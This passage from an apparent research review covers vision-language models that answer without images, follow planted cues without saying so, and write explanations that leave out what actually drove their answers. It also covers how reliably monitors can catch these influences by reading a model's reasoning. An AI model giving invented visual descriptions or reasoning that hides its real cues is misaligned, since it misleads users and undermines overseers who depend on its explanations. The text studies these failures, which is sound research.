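GPT-5.1, for example, correctly answered 456 of the 1,042 questions in MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark, without the images. Its accuracy was 43.8% without images and 61.5% with them, so its mirage score, the ratio of the two, is 71%. Across four models and six benchmarks, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average when they had no images. The scores for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical ones at the upper end.

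The mirage score doesn't correct for lucky guesses. One of the six benchmarks, VQA-RAD, as used here, consists of 430 yes/no questions about radiology images. A model that scores 70% with the pictures and guesses at random without them would have a mirage score of 71%. The mirage score therefore measures how much of a benchmark score a model can get without the picture, whether from lucky guesses or from clues in the wording.

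GPT-5.1's accuracy without the picture fell on all three benchmarks tested when Asadi and colleagues told it that the picture was missing and asked for its best guess. Blind tests that announce the missing picture, as many do, may therefore understate what a model can get from the text. They suggest that a model works in a different mode when it behaves as if a picture exists, and picks up patterns that it doesn't use when guessing. They acknowledge that they inferred this from scores and did not examine the models' internals.

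ReXVQA is a benchmark of about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on chest X-rays. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a text-only language model with 3 billion weights, on 100,000 of the benchmark's public questions and answers with the images removed. On the held-out test, the model beat every leading vision-language model they compared, and beat the radiologists by more than 10% on average. It also wrote explanations that were comparable to the human-written ones and sometimes indistinguishable from them.

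The small language model had studied 100,000 questions from the same source as the test, and learned which answers tend to go with which wordings in this benchmark. Nothing suggests that the radiologists had practised in the same way, so the result does not mean that the model reads X-rays better than a doctor. But the experiment does show that a right answer with a convincing radiological explanation does not establish that a model examined the X-ray, since this model produced both without an X-ray.

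### Cleaning the benchmarks

Asadi and colleagues propose removing every question that any of the models under comparison can answer without the picture. In a comparison of three models, this removed 77.0% of MicroVQA, 74.3% of the medical benchmark MedXpertQA-MM, and 75.3% of MMMU-Pro, a test of college-level knowledge. GPT-5.1's accuracy on MicroVQA fell from 61.5% to 15.4%.

Part of this is an effect of the filter. MicroVQA questions have up to five options. If three models guessed independently at random, at least one would be right on 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, of five-option questions, and the filter would delete all of those. It also deletes questions where a model's guess from the text happens to be right and keeps those where it is wrong, which helps explain how GPT-5.1 could score below the 20% expected from random choice. The researchers say the cleaned scores are good only for ranking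 the models used in the cleaning.

### Whether mirages occur when the picture is there

An experiment without pictures can't show what a model does when it has one. Asadi and colleagues do not claim that models never use images, and the patching experiments show that they often do. The worry is that a model may sometimes produce the same invented description even when it is given the picture.

In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this. They ran open models on each question with and without the picture. A reply given with the picture counted as mirage-like if the reply without it had the same answer and nearly the same words, and as genuine if the model without the picture had said it couldn't answer. Rewording a question slightly sometimes moved the reply from one group to the other, which gave them pairs with the same picture and almost the same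 question.

They then trained simple classifiers on the models' internal vectors. Given a single reply to a radiology question, a classifier told the groups apart 75.0% of the time for one model and 72.0% for another. Given the difference between the two members of a pair, it was right 97.4% and 96.0% of the time. On expert medical questions, accuracy on pairs was lower, at 71.0% and 76.2%.

So the models' internal states differ between the two groups even when the picture is present. But a reply can match its picture-free version because the picture confirmed what the question suggested, so "mirage-like" doesn't mean that the model ignored the picture. Ben-Levi and colleagues hypothesize that mirages have two causes, answers taken straight from the wording and false visual content that the model constructs internally, but they have not tested this by intervening in the models.

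### Why training allows it, and a remedy

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) attributes mirages to the same weakness that causes language priors, which is that training barely penalizes a model for ignoring the picture when the question makes the answer predictable. Across ten kinds of material, from chest X-rays to scanned documents, giving models the picture raised accuracy by between 1.2 and 77.3 points.

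Ordinary training data also contain no missing or mismatched pictures. Nothing in training ever penalises an invented description, because the situation never comes up.

The remedy is to train models on questions paired with pictures that don't support an answer. The researchers trained models on each question four times, with the right picture, a black picture, a wrong picture of the same kind and a wrong picture of another kind. They trained the models to decline in the last three cases. An earlier training stage had taught the models to match questions with the right pictures. The researchers tested 15 trained versions of 10 models on 1,000 new questions. Before training, the models answered as if they had valid evidence in 45.0% to 88.2% of the cases where they didn't, compared with 2.9% to 18.1% afterwards. Training models to refuse in general, without the altered pictures, did not have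 this effect.

Mirages on black pictures disappeared, and most of those that remained were on wrong pictures of the right kind, such as another person's X-ray. The drawback was that models sometimes refused to answer when the picture was fine. In four training runs of one model, this happened in 3.5% to 25.0% of valid cases, depending on chance differences in training. For users, a confident description becomes better evidence that a relevant picture was there, but it still isn't evidence that the parts described produced the answer.

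### Cues in the text and cues in the picture

Balasubramanian and colleagues planted cues in 100 questions that ask which of two boxed objects is closer to the camera. The text cues included a written hint, asterisks around one option and a change in the order of the options. The image cues included a hint written across the picture, a thicker box around one object and a swap of the objects' left and right positions.

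Each question came in two versions, one where the cue pointed to the right answer and one where it pointed to the wrong one. If the cue has no influence, a model should do better on the first version about as often as on the second. Write *a* for the number of questions that the model got right only with the helpful cue, and *b* for those it got right only with the misleading one. The researchers computed

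$$\chi^2 = \frac{(a-b)^2}{a+b}$$

and examined a model's reasoning only if this was large enough to be statistically significant. With *a* = 20 and *b* = 6, it is 196/26, or about 7.5, well above the usual threshold of 3.84. They then took the questions where the model's answer followed the cue, and GPT-4.1 sorted the reasoning by whether it relied on the cue, mentioned it but set it aside, or never mentioned it.

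Models trained with reinforcement learning, such as Gemini 2.5 and o4-mini, mentioned relying on cues much more often than other models, whose rate was close to zero. But even the models trained with reinforcement learning mentioned cues in the picture less often than cues in the text, and almost never mentioned the thickness of a box or the left-right position of an object. The researchers may have missed some mentions, because they had only a summary of o4-mini's reasoning and Gemini had to repeat its reasoning in its answer.

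Two more tests used cues that models had learned in ordinary training. On Waterbirds, all the models mentioned relying on the background at significant rates. On photographs of celebrities, where blond hair is more common among the women, no model's reasoning gave gender as a reason for its answer about hair color, although many mentioned gender. Balasubramanian and colleagues hypothesize that models name a cue when relying on it would seem reasonable, though they have no theory of why. For example, it is reasonable to take a lake as evidence of a water bird, but not to judge distance by the thickness of a box. If they are right, explanations are least complete when the model's actual reason is worst.

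They also noticed many cases of what they call inconsistent reasoning, where a model reasons correctly towards one answer and then abruptly gives the other. One model correctly described a refrigerator as farther away than a door, then concluded that the refrigerator was closer. Such a reversal is a warning even when the text doesn't mention a cue. Reversals were less common with cues in the picture, where the text was already least informative.

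### More disclosure with more error

One might hope that a model which mentions a cue is also better at resisting it. Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond What They Say*, tested this by comparing the same scenes under different cues. In one task, a model sees colored polygons and answers questions such as what color the eight-sided one is. The researchers added marks to the picture that endorsed a wrong color, and in a second condition also added a written hint for the same wrong color. They kept only scenes that the model had answered correctly without cues. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, there were 50:

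| What the model did | Marks in the picture | Marks and written hint |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the suggested wrong answer and mentioned a cue | 4 | 43 |
| Gave the suggested wrong answer and mentioned no cue | 40 | 6 |
| Resisted and mentioned a cue | 3 | 0 |
| Resisted and mentioned no cue | 3 | 1 |

With the marks alone, the model followed the cue in 4 + 40 = 44 scenes, and with the hint as well, in 43 + 6 = 49. Errors rose from 88% to 98%. Meanwhile the silent errors, where the explanation gave no sign of a cue, fell from 40 to 6. The rate of silent errors is the error rate multiplied by the share of errors that go unmentioned:

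$$\frac{44}{50}\times\frac{40}{44} = 80\%, \qquad \frac{49}{50}\times\frac{6}{49} = 12\%$$

The silent rate can fall while the model becomes easier to mislead, because the rate is a product. A developer who tracked only silent errors would conclude that adding a misleading hint had made the model much safer.

Silent errors fell by 68 points, a statistically clear drop. Errors rose by 10 points, with a 95% interval from 2 to 18, but the interval included zero after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. Three of the four open models showed the same pattern on polygons. On photographs with recolored objects, errors and silent errors both rose in all four. The researchers present the polygon result as a counterexample to the idea that disclosure indicates resistance, not as a general law. The result also doesn't show that mentioning a cue makes a model follow it, because the written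 hint made the suggestion both stronger and easier to mention.

Partial disclosure was common. Of the explanations for the 49 errors with both cues, 35 mentioned only the written hint, three only the marks, five both and six neither. A reader of those 35 could reasonably assume that the written hint was the only cue.

Asking for more honest reasoning, with visual evidence and a mention of any cues, didn't reliably help either. On 40 polygon scenes, silent errors fell from six to none, but the model still followed the cue in 39. On 65 photographs, the request was associated with a rise in the error rate from 83.1% to 95.4%.

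The behavior of commercial models varied with the task. On questions about artistic style and visual similarity, GPT-6-Luna followed the cues in 19 of 22 cases and never mentioned them. On polygons, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite followed them in 20 of 42 cases and mentioned a cue every time. These samples are too small to rank the models.

### Editing and cutting the reasoning

Planted cues reveal what an explanation leaves out. To test whether its contents had any effect on the answer, Liu and colleagues edited the explanations of DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner, two of the models that learned to zoom. In one condition, GPT-4o introduced small mistakes into the text. In another, they left the text alone and replaced each crop with one from the wrong part of the picture.

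On V*, the test of finding small details, mistakes in the text lowered DeepEyes's accuracy by 13.09 points and Pixel-Reasoner's by 8.20. Wrong crops lowered accuracy by 1.05 and 1.64 points, too little to distinguish from chance. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models largely ignore the crops. Like the researchers who repeated DeepEyes's training, they attribute this to rewards that the models can get as easily with a pointless crop as with a useful one.

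That conclusion may be too strong, because the experiment replaced the crop but kept the text the model had written. If a model reads a crop, writes "the cup is green" and answers from that sentence, the crop was essential, but replacing it afterwards would change nothing. The experiment measures how much the answer depends on the crop beyond what the text already provides. In Visual CoT, where a model answers from the crop without writing about it first, the choice of crop did matter.

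Separate evidence supports their suspicion, though. When they gave GPT-4o only the crops and the question, it answered correctly 59.41% of the time on V* with DeepEyes's crops and 40.98% with Pixel-Reasoner's, so the crops often didn't show what was needed.

Their remedy adds a term to the reward:

$$r = r_{\text{answer}} + r_{\text{format}} + \alpha\, s\,\frac{\bar m}{m}$$

Here *s* is 1 if another model can answer correctly from the crops alone and 0 otherwise, *m* is the amount of image data in the crops, $\bar m$ is the average of *m* over attempts at that question, and α sets the strength of the term. If the average is 600 and an attempt uses 400, the ratio $\bar m/m$ is 1.5. The ratio discourages the model from cropping nearly the whole picture, which would always be sufficient. A tiny crop that misses the object earns nothing, because *s* is 0.

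After this training, GPT-4o could answer from the crops alone in 75.92% of cases on V*. Wrong crops now lowered accuracy by 3.66 points, a statistically significant drop, while mistakes in the text lowered it by 17.80. The researchers found no consistent relation between accuracy and these measures of faithfulness.

The large effect of the text needs care too. Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, likewise report that wrong reasoning text substantially lowers the robustness and confidence of models trained with reinforcement learning. But reasoning text usually contains an answer as well as reasons, and Rahimiakbar and colleagues tried to separate the two. They gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B 50 photographs with misleading cues, and started its reply with different texts:

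| Text at the start of the reply | Correct answers out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| Its own reasoning with the cues | 3 |
| Its own reasoning from a run without cues | 30 |
| Only the answer from the run without cues | 38 |
| The reasoning without cues, with the answer taken out | 1 |

Good reasoning raised the score from 3 to 30, but the bare answer raised it more, and the reasoning with the answer removed had almost no effect. The comparison is imperfect because the texts differ in length and the edited reasoning was mostly generic remarks about strategy. More specific visual reasoning might have helped. Still, a change in the answer after the text is edited doesn't show that the reasons in the text produced the answer.

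Cutting a model's reasoning short tests whether the reasoning affects the answer without inserting text the model didn't write. In *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models*, Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues (2026) stopped 18 models after each reasoning step and asked for an answer. Many models gave their highest probability to their eventual answer before the reasoning began or within its first few steps, and the rest of the reasoning mostly strengthened that choice, whether or not it was correct.

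They also computed the share of wrong first answers that reasoning corrects, minus the share of right ones it spoils. If a model starts with 40 wrong answers and 60 right ones, and reasoning corrects 10 and spoils 3, the net gain is 10/40 − 3/60 = 0.20. On mathematics problems with diagrams, models trained to reason gained much more than ordinary ones, and their accuracy rose steadily as they kept more of their reasoning. On ScienceQA, most models were nearly as accurate with little of their reasoning as with all of it.

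The written steps of reasoning-trained models therefore contributed something to the answers on the mathematics problems, but little on school science questions.

### Noticing a difference and describing another

Lv and colleagues tried to catch unfaithful reasoning with pairs of nearly identical photographs, which leave little room for guessing from the wording. SPD-Faith Bench has 3,000 pairs that differ in the color, position or presence of one to five objects. One check is to ask a model whether the two pictures are the same and, separately, whether they are different. A model that answers "yes" to both has contradicted itself. GPT-4o did this for 5.0% of easy pairs with a single difference and 22.8% of hard ones, but Qwen2.5-VL-7B contradicted itself less on hard pairs (12.2%) than on easy ones (23.0%).

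When the images had several differences, GLM-4.5V detected a change 92.5% of the time but scored only 58.3% on how well its reasoning matched the real changes. Lv and colleagues call this gap "seeing but lying" and distinguish two kinds of failure. In one, the model's attention map misses the changed region and the model guesses. In the other, the map covers the right region but the text describes the wrong change. An attention map is not enough evidence of lying, because the model may have misread the region it attended to, for example by mistaking a dump truck for a pickup. Their reasoning score compares the text with the pictures, so it measures grounding rather than faithfulness.

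Their diagnosis is that image vectors get too little weight in the early layers and less still as the reasoning grows longer. In deeper layers, the parts of the network that hold general knowledge then pull the result away from the picture. Their remedy, SAGE, needs no further training. It increases the weight on image vectors, damps those later parts by up to a tenth when they diverge from the visual signal, and compares each candidate word's score *s* with its score when the most relevant region is masked:

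$$s_{\text{final}} = s_{\text{full}} + 0.5 \times \max(0,\ s_{\text{full}} - s_{\text{masked}})$$

If "red" scores 4 with the full picture and 3 with the region masked, SAGE raises its score to 4.5, while a word that scores 4 both ways stays at 4. With SAGE, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's reasoning score rose from 29.5 to 33.7, a modest gain that still leaves most of the reasoning at odds with the pictures. Making the wording depend more on the image removes one source of false descriptions, but it doesn't establish that the description led to the answer.

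### The case for imperfect reasoning text

Someone could accept all of these results and still want models to write out their reasoning. Even an incomplete account of the computation is useful if it differs, often enough, between cases where something went wrong and cases where nothing did.

Some evidence suggests that stated reasoning can reveal what produced an answer. Reinforcement-trained models mention many of the cues that mislead them, and abrupt reversals in their reasoning reveal some of the others. When a model needs the written steps to solve a problem, those steps must carry some of the information it uses. *Faithfulness of Natural Language Explanations for Vision Language Models* reports that models generally score high on counterfactual tests, although unfaithful cases persist. The study also found that explanations were more faithful when the model answered before explaining,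 which is another reason not to assume that reasoning explains an answer just because it comes first.

The defence depends on the model needing the text to reach its answer. The less it needs to write down, the more the text can leave out about how it got there. Late in 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and OpenAI researchers found that this ability closely tracks improvements in pretraining.

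Detecting what influenced an answer by reading the reasoning also depends on the reader knowing what to look for, and outside an experiment nobody can tell the reader which cue to expect. Sánchez Villegas and colleagues planted hints such as "A professor at Stanford has indicated the answer is B" beside problems contained entirely in a picture, then had another model read the reasoning. When they told this model that there might be a hint, it could often detect the influence in models trained to reason, because these tended to mention the hint. When they asked it only whether the answer relied on the text or the picture, it did worse, because long, fluent reasoning that followed the hint looked like reasoning from the diagram. With ordinary models, asking about text or picture worked better than mentioning a possible hint, because their reasoning was shorter and its mismatch with the picture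 was easier to spot.

Finally, how well an explanation indicates whether a cue influenced the answer has to be measured for each model and task. In the polygon scenes with marks in the picture, Qwen2.5-VL-7B mentioned a cue in 4 of the 44 cases where it followed the marks and 3 of the 6 where it resisted them. Mentioning a cue was, if anything, a sign of resistance, though six cases are very few. Of the 43 explanations that mentioned no cue, 40 came with an answer that had followed one. By contrast, Claude Haiku 5.5, tested on 49 photographs with recolored objects, gave nine explanations that mentioned no cue, and it had resisted the cue in all nine.
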